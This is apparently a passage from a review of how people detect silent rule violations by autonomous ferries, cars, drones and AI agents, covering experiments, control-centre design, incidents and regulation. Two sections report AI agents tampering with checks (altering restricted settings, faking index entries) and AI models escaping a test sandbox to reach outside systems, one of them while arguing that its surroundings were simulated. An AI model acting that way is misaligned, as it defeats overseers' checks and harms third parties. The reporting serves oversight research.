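| Condition | Three open-weight models | One commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 38.9% | 0% |
| Alone, urged to finish | 68.8% | 27.1% |
| Urged, silent overseer | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| Urged, assenting overseer | 48.6% | 6.2% |
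| Urged, delegating overseer | 65.3% | 6.2% |
| Urged, questioning overseer | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Urging clearly increased violations, and did so in all four models. The evidence that questioning reduces them is weaker than Lee and colleagues suggest. They pool the silent, assenting and delegating overseers and find significantly more violations than with the questioning one, but most of that difference comes from the delegating overseer. In the open-weight models, violation rates with the silent and assenting overseers were within seven percentage points of the rate with the questioning one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. On the customer list, questioning did no better than delegating. Even a silent overseer was associated with far fewer violations than no overseer, perhaps because the runs with overseers also paused for approval before the agent's first change.

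Even without an overseer, telling agents to write down the basis for each decision also reduced the violation rate in the three models tested, from 51% to 35%; under questioning, the rate was 25%. One of the three models did not improve.

Several agents got past the checks by changing a setting reserved for the release manager or raising the size limit. One deleted protected records and put back index entries with invented values, which would satisfy a check that looked only for the entries. The researchers' test for tampering missed some cases that another test caught. These rates don't apply to a ferry's planning software, but the tampering is a good reason to keep a monitor where the system it checks can't alter it. A supervisor with five vehicles could hardly question every step, but could demand a reason whenever a vehicle proposes to leave its approved route, provided the vehicle reports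 the proposal.

Monitors can also look for signs of trouble in an agent's behaviour without checking a particular rule. *CURA* (2026) tested such alarms on agents that were not trying to evade them. The alarms caught 61% of failures in tasks that spanned several applications, where a failing agent tended to struggle for a long time, but only 22% in web-browser tasks. They did worst where failures were quick and looked normal. The same threshold gave three times the false alarm rate when a more advanced planning model was in charge, so fleet operators who relied on such alarms would need to recalibrate them after a major software update.

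### Limits nobody encoded and faults in common

None of the thresholds or command filters described here would detect a violation of the regatta closure, yet a test that scored the ferry's monitor against the route file would give it a perfect score. Unless camera software flags the scene as unusual, someone has to tell the control centre about the closure.

A fault that affects both the vehicle and its monitor can be almost as hard to detect. If the position estimate places the ferry 20 metres too far inside the corridor, an alert set 10 metres inside the edge will sound when the ferry is already 10 metres outside it. The supervisor then has 30 seconds to act, instead of the 70 they would have with an accurate estimate. Without the 10-metre margin, they would have only 10 seconds. A margin gives some protection against errors engineers can estimate in advance, but none against an error larger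 than they allowed for.

A radar that measures the distance to the breakwater directly would give better protection, because it doesn't depend on the position estimate. The monitor could raise an alert whenever the radar reading doesn't match that estimate, but rain, waves and passing boats would cause more false alerts. Separate sensors are also not enough if the monitors share their other data. Two monitors from different suppliers will both fail to warn about the regatta if they load the same out-of-date route file.

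## Interviews, shadow trials and design studies in control centres

Someone has to tell the control centre about events such as a regatta, and designers have to decide what its screens show when the software has missed a problem. They have few working centres to learn from. In *Design for Resilient Human-System Interaction in Autonomy*, Veitch, Kaland and Alsos (2021) found only a handful of control centres for uncrewed ships, none with a proven way of operating. Researchers therefore analyse the work on paper, question people who do similar jobs and build prototypes. These methods rarely produce error rates, but they can reveal problems that nobody thought to include in an experiment.

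### Analysing the job on paper

Task analysis breaks a job into goals and smaller steps. Keeping the ferry in its corridor, for example, involves checking its position, comparing that with the corridor's edge, working out why the ferry has moved, choosing a command, sending it and confirming that the ferry has carried it out. The analyst then asks what information each step needs and where it comes from. An alarm started this sequence on Monday but nothing did on Tuesday, so a procedure that begins "when the alarm sounds" would not have covered what happened on Tuesday.

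Hazard analysis starts from the supervisor's commands instead. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which researchers regard as one of the most promising methods for autonomous ships. For each command, analysts ask what happens if the supervisor doesn't give it when needed, gives it when not needed, gives it too early or too late, ends it too soon or continues it too long, or gives the wrong one. If the supervisor doesn't order the drifting ferry to hold position, the ferry hits the breakwater. If the supervisor gives the order needlessly, the ferry may stop in front of another vessel. The method needs no accident records, so it suits autonomous ships, few of which exist yet, but it finds only hazards the analysts can imagine.

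Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of autonomous and remotely operated ships, and found that unsafe human actions cluster in emergencies and when people switch from supervising a ship to controlling it. One hazard analysis they cite found about 51% more scenarios for unsafe decisions in remote control than in supervision. This figure counts entries in the analysis, not mistakes people made. Supervision has fewer entries because a supervisor who is only watching has one main decision, whether to take control. Missing a violation that came without warning counts as one entry, "failure to take over when required", however often it happens.

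The review also sorts events by who detects the problem. In three of its five scenarios, the ship's software detects it, and the supervisor accepts the software's solution, rejects it or has to find one alone. In the fourth, only the supervisor detects it, and in the fifth, nobody does. Silent violations fall under the last two, where a display that explains the software's reasoning helps least because the software has not detected a problem.

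Researchers often combine these methods. In a doctoral thesis on uncrewed ships, Lynch studied supervisors' decisions and trust, then predicted errors that the design of a control centre might cause.

### Ships that are meant to leave their route

An autonomous ship near the coast has to leave its planned route to avoid other vessels, so a deviation is not in itself a violation. It is dangerous when a fault or wrong information causes it. The Boundaries of Autonomy project studied how people ashore could detect and diagnose such deviations in time. A programme based at York funded the project. The Swedish university KTH carried it out with the firms Carmenta, Undheim Systems and Vindö Marin, according to KTH's *Assuring autonomous ships can operate as safely as manned ships*.

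According to the University of York's *Boundaries Of AUTonomy (BOAUT)*, the team defined an ODD for ships that a control centre monitors near the coast, and checked it in simulations and under real conditions. They then explored how supervisors could use their wider view of the traffic to recognise a deviation that the ship should not have made.

The project included shadow trials with maritime practitioners. In a shadow trial, staff follow operations without controlling them. *P06.09.03 Validation Strategy*, a plan for testing remote airport towers, calls this "shadow passive mode", in which the new system plays no active part in air traffic control. When staff shadow live traffic, they face real weather, real radio calls and long quiet periods, and their mistakes harm nobody. But the trial can't show whether an intervention would have worked, and it may include hardly any violations. At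 the rates assumed earlier, a supervisor with five ferries would meet a violation without an alert about once every 400 hours, so observing ten would take some 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's work.

Scripted scenarios avoid the wait for something to go wrong. *Engineer-Centred Design Factors and Methodological Approach for Maritime Autonomy Emergency Response Systems* (Asplund and Ulfvengren, 2022) reports think-aloud interviews from the same project, in which participants explained their reasoning as they worked. Eight staff of the Swedish maritime and transport administrations took part in three-hour sessions. In each session, they used a professional traffic-monitoring system to work through three to five of ten scenarios. In every scenario, an autonomous ship got into difficulty because of failed components, unexpected surroundings or both. The system showed warnings on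 a sea chart, and participants could open the ship's sensor data and health status. If they wanted to telephone someone, an interviewer supplied the answer.

These experts often explained warnings away. Several did not look into what a clear warning was about, saying that ships meet all the time and that an autonomous ship must cope with it. One participant dismissed a warning without realising that components on the ship had broken down. The participant checked the ship's new route and noticed that it ended at a different destination, but decided that this could be fixed later.

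Another participant saw no reason to worry about a group of kayaks, because the ship should recognise them easily. When the interviewer asked again, the participant reasoned that a nervous kayaker might turn back into the ship's path, so the group would be worth watching. The follow-up question seems to have prompted this second thought. A supervisor working alone would not be asked it, so people probably reason more carefully in think-aloud interviews than they would at work. Asplund and Ulfvengren make a similar point about the pace of the interviews, which felt unhurried and favoured analysis over quick judgement.

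According to York's summary, the project "demonstrated and validated" how staff can detect and diagnose hazardous deviations in time. The interviews are not evidence of how often staff would succeed, because Asplund and Ulfvengren did not treat the scenarios' outcomes as important. They also left out ships that send no signal because they don't detect that they have exceeded their design limits. The study had no condition without warnings and was not meant to evaluate the display, although Zhang and colleagues appear to credit it with showing that warnings on the chart made people more responsive and confident.

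The interviews are more useful as a source of ideas. Asplund and Ulfvengren suggest letting supervisors send the ship a hint, such as that one kayak is turning back, so that they have an option between doing nothing and taking full control. For supervisors who don't know the coast, they would mark critical areas on the chart, such as a bend where local crews avoid meeting in fog. They would also show reports from the public, each rated for certainty. A ship's software probably won't use such reports, but a phone call from a yacht club might be the only way the control centre hears about the regatta.

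### Blame without influence

York lists unfair blame among the concerns from the shadow trials. When the automation breaks down, people may hold the supervisor responsible even though the supervisor had no meaningful influence on what happened.

Tuesday's ferry shows how this could happen. A recording would show the breakwater growing larger on one of the supervisor's screens for almost a minute, and anyone who replayed it would know where to look. But the supervisor had several screens and no reason to prefer that one. By the earlier scanning calculation, someone who watches nine ferries in strict rotation will look too late about half the time without doing anything wrong, so the decision that mattered was to give one person nine ferries.

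Traffic staff also need authority to influence a ship. Swedish traffic centres can advise ships but not give them orders, so their staff could notice a violation in time and still be unable to stop it. One of Asplund and Ulfvengren's participants, watching an autonomous ship approach divers, thought traffic staff should be able to slow such a ship or even drop its anchor when there was no time to call anyone.

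Engineers may worry about blame too. Asplund and Ulfvengren point out that a supervisor needs the most help when most of the ship's technology is failing, which is also when the information on the screen is most likely to be wrong and its suppliers are most exposed to blame. A company might be tempted to switch off its information services and leave the supervisor with rudimentary controls. The researchers propose giving engineers quick feedback from operations, including near misses and events that people on other vessels merely found odd. This would help with silent violations in particular, because a control centre's own records won't include a violation it never noticed.

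### How long a captain needs

Researchers can ask experts to estimate quantities that nobody has measured. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues did this in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025) to estimate how long a person needs to take over an autonomous ship. They surveyed 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge by a junior officer, reasoning that an ordinary ship is already autonomous from the perspective of a captain asleep in a cabin.

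The captains estimated that they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes in routine cases. The longest estimates were 10 and 30 minutes. Experience made no difference, with a correlation close to zero. The captains also recalled particular calls:

| | Most recent emergency call | Most stressful call |
|---|---|---|
| Time to take over | 3.2 min | 3.1 min |
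| Time available | 10.3 min | 8.1 min |
| Difference | 7.1 min | 5.0 min |

A safe design has to allow for slow responses, even though the averages leave a comfortable margin. Nine captains said they needed five minutes in an emergency, and a ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles in that time. Rødseth and Wennersberg's rule is that automation must be able to predict further ahead than the longest time a person needs, which would require ten minutes here, not three.

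The captains were relying on memory, and only 37 of them answered every question. The times also include the walk to the bridge, which a supervisor at a desk doesn't have to make. But every captain in the survey had a colleague on the bridge who had noticed the problem and could explain it, and the supervisor doesn't. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 captains found the officer's handover effective, but only 18 found the bridge's alarms and messages effective, and 11 called them ineffective. Wróbel and colleagues conclude that designers should rethink automatic alerts before people ashore have to rely on them alone. The survey didn't measure how long a captain takes to notice a problem that no one reports.

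A list of limits or alerts compiled from interviews can miss unusual events if the interviewers ask only about the usual ones. Nobody mentioned fire when asked for the usual reasons for a call, and it came up only when the team asked about the most stressful one. Similarly, an engineer who asks ferry captains what usually goes wrong may hear about currents and traffic but not about regattas.

### A control centre for one supervisor

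Veitch, Kaland and Alsos designed a control centre at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) by following an international standard for human-centred design. Under the standard, designers study who will use a system and where, specify what those people need, build something, test it with them and repeat the process.

Six university staff first identified who had a stake in the centre and what they needed. The team also visited people with comparable jobs: air traffic controllers who run remote towers from Bodø and the safety host on a self-driving city bus. The controllers turned on sound from the airfield to hear the aircraft engines, which persuaded the team that sound matters for awareness at a distance. Thirteen people, with backgrounds from space control rooms to self-driving cars, then discussed a physical 1:20 model of the room. Their comments shaped a more detailed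 model and then the full-size room, which was still under construction when the paper appeared.

The centre starts with one supervisor and one vessel. The team planned to add more vessels and a team of supervisors only after showing that the risk with one vessel was acceptable. This order makes sense for violations that come without warning, because a supervisor with one ferry doesn't have to switch between vessels to check it.

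Participatory design of this kind can show what people believe they need, but it is weaker at showing what they would fail to notice. Only one participant, who joined remotely, was an experienced marine navigator, and Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that more seafarers would have helped. The paper also describes the centre mainly as a backup. When the ship's software can't solve a problem, the ship goes into a safe state and waits for a person, but it won't do this if the software fails to detect the problem. The team equipped the room for simulation so that researchers could run repeatable tests. Such a design needs tests like NTNU's later ferry experiment, in which people did worse without decision support.

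### Getting back into the picture

In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* (2021), Porathe, also from NTNU, asks what a supervisor should see when an alarm sounds on a ship they haven't looked at for some time. Porathe proposes a "quickly-getting-into-the-loop" display that opens automatically with the alarm. It would first show only the immediate situation, then the ship software's interpretation of it and planned action, and finally a short list of other actions the supervisor could choose. A timer would count down to when the software acts on its own.

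This rests on the rule that the system must always have a plan. It may request advice and be overruled, but it must not hand over a ship and stop planning. Porathe has in mind Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the automation returned control to pilots who could not make sense of their instruments. The display would therefore cover only decisions one to ten minutes ahead and leave more urgent ones to the software. The ferry's 50 seconds are shorter than that, so by this reasoning it should hold position before requesting advice.

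In one sketch for a small ferry in Trondheim, the screen lists each step of the crossing and the time left in it, such as 39 seconds until docking begins. When another vessel approaches, a solid green line shows the turn the ferry has chosen. Dashed green lines show other turns that the collision rules allow. Yellow and red lines show turns that the rules forbid. The supervisor can click on any of the lines.

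Porathe also proposes that the control centre run a copy of the ship's decision software, fed with the same data. If the link failed, the copy would go on predicting what the ship was doing, which might keep the supervisor oriented through a short outage. It could also mislead the supervisor, because it would repeat the ship's mistake if given the same wrong position, and after the link failed it would show the ferry on course even if the ferry were drifting. The copy might be more useful as a check while the link is up, since a disagreement between the two despite identical data would probably mean that something on board was faulty.

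This was all desk research, because the pandemic prevented interviews and tests with users. Porathe also acknowledges the main limitation, which is that no display will open if the software hasn't detected a problem, and the display will waste the supervisor's time if the software has misdiagnosed it. No display would have opened on Tuesday, and the supervisor would have seen the ordinary screen.

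### What draws a supervisor's eye

Whether anyone notices Tuesday's drift then depends on where they happen to look. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) describes a tool that helps robot supervisors work out why they look where they do. It tracks their eyes while they watch two robots through six camera views. Afterwards it replays some of the moments when their gaze moved, and they record why they left one view and why they went to the other. A language model groups these reasons into patterns, such as leaving a robot once it has put an object down, and the supervisors can correct the patterns.

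Twelve novices tried it with eight minutes of recorded video. For each kind of robot activity, the team divided the activity's share of gaze shifts by its share of the time. Precise work with the gripper scored above one, meaning it drew more gaze shifts than its duration would predict. Driving and standing idle scored below one. If the same holds for ferries, a vessel drifting steadily sideways will attract little attention because it looks like a vessel under way.

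Attention also depended on whether people understood what a robot was doing. When its purpose was unclear, they watched passively. One participant was bored by a stuck robot until it seemed to find something new. Designers might therefore improve monitoring by making a vehicle's purpose easier to see, as well as by rearranging the screens.

The explanations are less reliable than the eye tracking. One participant could not tell whether the replay had restored a real memory or created a false one. Participants also had to talk to the robots as they watched, which may have changed where they looked. Zhou and colleagues have not yet tested the tool with professionals or alerts, or shown that a display built on someone's patterns improves their supervision. If a supervisor missed a problem in a drill, a control centre could still use the replay to find out whether they never looked at the ferry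 or looked and saw nothing wrong. The centre and its supervisors would need to agree beforehand how long to keep the recordings, because several participants worried about privacy and the data could also be used to assign blame.

### Design advice and the evidence for it

Work on remote supervision repeatedly recommends showing the system's limits on the display, showing the vehicle's planned actions, giving a reason for every stop, and confirming normal operation. Experiments have tested some of these recommendations more than others. In *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain*, Saghafian, Park and colleagues (2025) searched for empirical studies of such principles at sea since 2013 and included only eight, one of which covers the design of the NTNU control centre.

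| Advice | Closest experimental test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Show the limits and the remaining margin | Apparently none with remote supervisors | Unknown |
| Show intent | Planned path projected on the road for drivers | More trust, no clear increase in takeovers |
| Show intent and reasoning | Explanations of a ship's collision avoidance for navigators | Better awareness, but sometimes passive decisions |
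| Give a reason for every stop | Coventry's text messages, present in every trial | People followed them closely; no comparison without them |
| Confirm normal operation | Coventry's amber border, withheld without notice | More interventions, needed or not |
| Recommend an action | NASA's assistant for drone pilots | Every pilot acted, though many had not without it |

Saghafian and colleagues report that in a test with navigators by Madsen and colleagues (2025), too much explanation made some people less active. Zhang and colleagues find that explanations improve understanding more reliably than trust, and do not always improve situation awareness. Showing intent also works less well when the data are wrong. In a survey of 69 Swedish ship pilots, also in Saghafian and colleagues' review, many valued a tool that predicts the ship's course but struggled to detect errors in the sensors it relies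 on.

Showing the limits on the map is worth testing first, because it could help with silent violations in two ways. A supervisor could see the ferry's symbol outside the corridor even if the alert failed to arrive. Someone who knew about the regatta could also see that the map still showed the whole crossing as open. Like the other displays, it would not reveal that the ferry's displayed position was wrong.

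Ole Andreas Alsos, one of the designers of the NTNU centre, complains in the Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *When technology takes the night watch* that developers spend enormous sums on testing the technology but often hardly test whether people can use it safely. The article's example of a testable requirement is that, after an hour's training, 95% of certified navigators should be able to activate a function within 30 seconds. A ferry company could set a similar requirement for silent violations, for example that supervisors must notice an unannounced drift within 20 seconds in 95% of trials. On the earlier scanning figures, a supervisor with five ferries would reach the right screen in time in only 87% of cases. With four ferries, they would always reach it in time, so the test would show how often they recognised the drift.

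## Incidents, operating records and rules from deployed systems

Companies have tested autonomous cars on public roads for more than a decade, but their records contain little about how often people miss silent violations, because a company can record only what a person noticed or a system detected.

### Reaction times that start at the alert

Between September 2014 and November 2015, companies testing cars in California had to report each time a driver took over from the automation. Dixit, Chand and Nair analysed these reports in *Autonomous Vehicles* (2016). After system failures, Google's test drivers took control in an average of 0.83 seconds across 165 cases, and Mercedes-Benz's in 0.84 seconds across 487. The standard deviation at Mercedes-Benz was 0.90 seconds, larger than the mean, so some takeovers must have been much slower than average.

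Under California's rule, these times were measured from when an alert notified the driver of a failure, so they exclude the time needed to notice one. Failures without an alert were not timed. The times are much shorter than the 29 seconds that remote operators of off-road vehicles needed to understand a reported problem, but the California drivers were trained, had only one car to watch and were sitting at its wheel.

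The same reports contain some evidence about silent problems. Google listed 69 occasions when the driver had to take over for safety without being prompted. In its simulations of what would have happened otherwise, 13 of the 69 ended in a collision, or about one per 33,000 miles of automated driving. The state's definition gives no starting point for timing these takeovers, and the list can't include problems that the driver missed and that did no harm.

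Drivers took over on their own initiative more often in months with more automatic disengagements (correlation 0.73). Dixit and colleagues attribute this to lost trust, but it could also reflect a difference between companies. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz supplied the data, and Google averaged 1.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles while Mercedes-Benz averaged 980. A company with less mature software would have more takeovers of both kinds even if its drivers' trust never changed.

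### What companies must report now

California has since dropped these reports. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 rules explains that a company must now report a takeover only when a test driver responds to a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. The old rule also covered precautionary and routine takeovers, which the department thought were obscuring the important ones. That concern is fair, but a takeover that stops a properly working car from breaking a traffic rule may no longer appear in the figures.

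The new rules also require companies to report hard braking and immobilised vehicles, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Since July 2026, police officers who see an alleged traffic violation can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", and the company has 72 hours to respond (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). These notices can put a violation on record even if the car's own software missed it.

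The federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires routine reports only of crashes. *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report certain crashes in which the automation was engaged at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. Reports of the most serious crashes are due within five days, and the rest by the middle of the following month. A car that drives down a closed road without hitting anything triggers no report. The form has an entry for whether the vehicle was within its ODD, but companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential both that entry and the written account of what happened, the two that would help most in identifying a silent violation.

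### The alert in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was in the car but, like a remote supervisor, had the job of watching automation that seldom needed help. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings on the crash in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software reclassified her several times and had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so it never predicted her path correctly. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back emergency braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and it did not alert the driver during that second. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver had been looking down, at a phone according to the NTSB. She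 looked up about a second before the impact and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before it.

Under California's rule, her reaction time was 0.18 seconds, less than a quarter of the average test driver's. Judged by reaction time alone, this would be among the best takeovers ever recorded, but she was evidently responding to what she saw and not to the alert.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency. Some months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people in each car to one. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, which sets a precedent for control-room staff who fear being blamed when automation fails.

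### A wrong answer about a school bus

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, has repeatedly had trouble following such rules. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025. Its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one media report, about a car in Atlanta, and no complaints from the public or the manufacturer. In December, Waymo recalled its software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus and then drove on too early.

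A month later, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, uses video to reconstruct what followed. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Four human drivers passed the bus before a remote supervisor in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and another driver followed it. Nobody was hurt.

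The limit was clear and the car had sent a query about it in time, so this began as the kind of case that supervisors are there for. The supervisor's wrong answer then made a silent violation likely. A runtime monitor that accepted the answer would have had no basis for raising an alert as the car pulled away, because it would have been applying the right rule to the supervisor's wrong information about the situation.

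Waymo and six other companies had told a US senator that their cars would disregard dangerous advice. Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the report of that inquiry, cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt this. It also raises the possibility that the supervisor lacked a US driving licence or was looking at outdated pictures, but neither seems likely. The staff whom Waymo does not require to hold a US licence work overseas, and the average delay it gives for its domestic staff is 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when a bus is standing still. The supervisor may have been misled by the traffic driving past the bus, or have answered a yes-or-no question too quickly after being shown an unfamiliar scene. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and its preliminary report doesn't give the time between question and answer.

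The Austin school district reported this incident and others like it. Its buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing the stop arms, so equipment independent of Waymo's cars and control centres detected the problem. Few of the limits a robotaxi must keep to are monitored by outside cameras.

In November 2026, NHTSA began to review whether the recall had worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the known incidents occurred after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. The update did not end the problem, but the count is a poor measure of whether the problem grew, because by then school districts and reporters knew what to look for.

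A remote supervisor could have prevented the violation in Austin because the car was stationary, but many dangers leave no time to intervene. In January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles an hour in Santa Monica braked but hit a child, who had minor injuries. The NTSB's account first mentions the remote supervisor after the collision, when the supervisor called the emergency services and gave directions for moving the car to the kerb.

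### Crashes caused by the intervention

Tesla's remote staff can drive its robotaxis as well as advise them, at up to 10 miles an hour. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes in which they were doing so:

| Date | Why the car needed help | What the remote driver hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | It would not move forward | A metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
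| January 2026 | An employee in the car asked for help with navigation | A construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | It had stopped in a dead-end street | A hidden tree stump | 2 mph |

In each case someone knew that the car needed help and a person responded, so alerts and staffing worked. The failure came when the remote driver acted. A person on the spot might have seen the stump or felt the kerb. Crash reports include only the interventions that ended in a collision, so Electrek's observation that every reported intervention ended in one doesn't show how often interventions fail. Tesla doesn't publish the total number of interventions, so nobody outside the company can tell whether three crashes is a lot relative to that total.

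Such cases are also easy to miss in the filings. Until May 2026, Tesla was the only robotaxi company that withheld all its written accounts as confidential. Tesla marked the form's entry for who was driving as "remote" only for the Houston crash, so a researcher who searched that entry alone would have found one of the three cases.

Two other Tesla crashes look more like silent failures. In September 2025 a car turning into a parking lot in Austin hit a metal chain across the entrance, and in May 2026 another did the same in Dallas. Electrek's account mentions no alert or request for help before either crash. A thin chain is hard for cameras to detect, and a remote supervisor watching the same images might also have missed it.

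### AI agents that left their test environment

AI agents that work on computers can also cross a boundary without anyone noticing. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models left their intended test environment during cybersecurity evaluations and reached other organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the company that built the tests knew this.

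Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the timeline for three such incidents. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July and by the next day had found the three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected anything. One model had stopped after identifying its surroundings as real, but this did not alert staff to the incident.

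In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, from January. The July search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found those runs in August while collecting records for METR, an outside evaluation group. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An initial scan for signs such as public web addresses picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

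These violations went unnoticed for about three months in one case and seven in another. Another company's announcement led to the discovery in July, and a gap in the first search led to the one in August. Anthropic acknowledges that watching the test logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The incidents show how long a violation can last when an organisation trusts a barrier without checking it. They don't measure how well supervisors detect silent violations, since nobody seems to have been watching the runs as they happened.

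Anthropic later tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the behaviour. Those that block actions as they happen reliably caught it. Those that read a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed one of the incidents, because the model had written arguments that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated them as valid.

### How companies staff remote assistance

Waymo has about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is about 43 cars per person. *Who Will Drive Automated Vehicles?* (Schwindt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) cites two other companies that planned for only ten vehicles per person.

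One person could not watch 43 cars at once, because at six seconds per screen, the scanning formula gives an average wait of two minutes before the person sees a violation. Waymo's cars instead send staff a question when the software is uncertain how to proceed, and the software may accept or reject the answer. The other companies in Markey's inquiry described similar arrangements, in which staff respond to requests from the car. Staff would not normally learn of a violation that did not trigger a question.

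All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help, but Waymo's staffing figures set an upper limit on how much help its cars can receive. Seventy people can provide 70 hours of help in an hour, or 84 seconds per car if all 3,000 are on the road. Drone research suggests that people do noticeably worse once they are busy more than 70% of the time, which would lower the practical limit to about a minute. Help could come in one long session or several short ones, so these limits give little indication of the number of requests.

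An average also doesn't show what happens on bad days. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that a power cut in December 2025 stalled nearly 1,600 Waymo cars. With 70 people on duty, each would have about 23 stalled cars to handle, and pooling staff doesn't help when all the cars need attention at once.

Waymo's remote centres are in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. About half its remote staff work overseas, and it was the only one of the seven companies to have them there. Location has since become a selling point. In August 2026 the trucking company Bot Auto announced that its remote assistants would be based in the United States (Guthrie, 2026, *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations*).

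Markey's office objects to overseas staff partly because of delay. Waymo gave average one-way delays of 250 milliseconds for overseas staff and 150 for staff in the United States. Other companies' averages ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility gave a worst case of 500. Tesla, whose staff can drive the cars remotely, gave no figure. Research cited in the report suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a limit for giving advice. When a car has stopped to wait for advice, an extra tenth of a second should matter much less than whether the advice is right.

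At Waymo, only a US-based team may remotely move a stopped car, and only at 2 miles an hour with the steering at fixed angles. In February 2026 Waymo said it had never used this function outside training. These limits would have prevented the two faster Tesla crashes, though perhaps not the one with the stump.

### Rules on assignment and alerts

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance for cars. Rules for other vehicles, and in other countries, differ mainly in whether they rely on a person or the vehicle to detect a problem.

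Since 2016, the US rule for small drones, Part 107, has barred one person from flying more than one drone at a time and required that the pilot or an observer be able to see it. This is the strictest form of dedicated assignment, and it gives someone a chance to notice a drone going astray even if no alert sounds. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive the one-drone limit for applicants who show that they can operate safely, and it has done so for light shows in which one pilot controls hundreds of drones. In August 2025 it proposed separate rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight, which would let one person oversee several highly automated drones. That person could not see the drones directly or watch just one, and so would depend on alerts to notice a problem.

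Germany's law on autonomous driving, in force since July 2021, requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can remotely switch off the automation and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. It doesn't limit how many vehicles one person may supervise. The vehicle must recognise when it reaches its limits, put itself in a safe state and inform the supervisor. Schwindt and colleagues, who studied the draft bill, conclude that the supervisor doesn't have to watch each vehicle continuously, only to notice its fault messages and requests. Because these duties begin with a signal from the vehicle, a supervisor who misses a violation that the vehicle didn't report has probably done nothing wrong.

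The IMO code for autonomous ships falls between these two. It sets goals and leaves companies to show how they will meet them, including how many ships one person can handle. Its fallback rule relies on the ship to detect that it has left its operational envelope, but the code also requires a display of link status, so a supervisor can see when silence might mean a lost connection. The IMO plans a mandatory version for 2032.

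The British government's code of practice for trials sets a stricter standard, requiring a driver or operator, inside or outside the vehicle, who is ready, able and willing to take control. One person supervising 43 cars would find that standard hard to meet. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will allow licensed operators to run services without such a person, and the government has planned to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027.

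| Rules | Vehicles per person | Who is expected to notice a problem |
|---|---|---|
| US small drones (Part 107) | One, unless waived | The pilot or an observer |
| Germany's technical supervisor | No set number | The vehicle |
| IMO's code for ships | No set number | Mainly the ship, with link status shown ashore |
| British code for trials | No set number, but the person must be ready to take control | The driver or operator |

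California's 2026 rules, unlike the others, address vehicles that give no warning because nobody has entered the limit they are breaking. Officials can declare an emergency zone, and autonomous cars must then leave it and stay out, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A company whose cars don't comply may have its permit restricted or suspended. A harbour authority with the same power could have sent the regatta closure to the ferry company as a binding order instead of a notice that somebody had to remember to enter.

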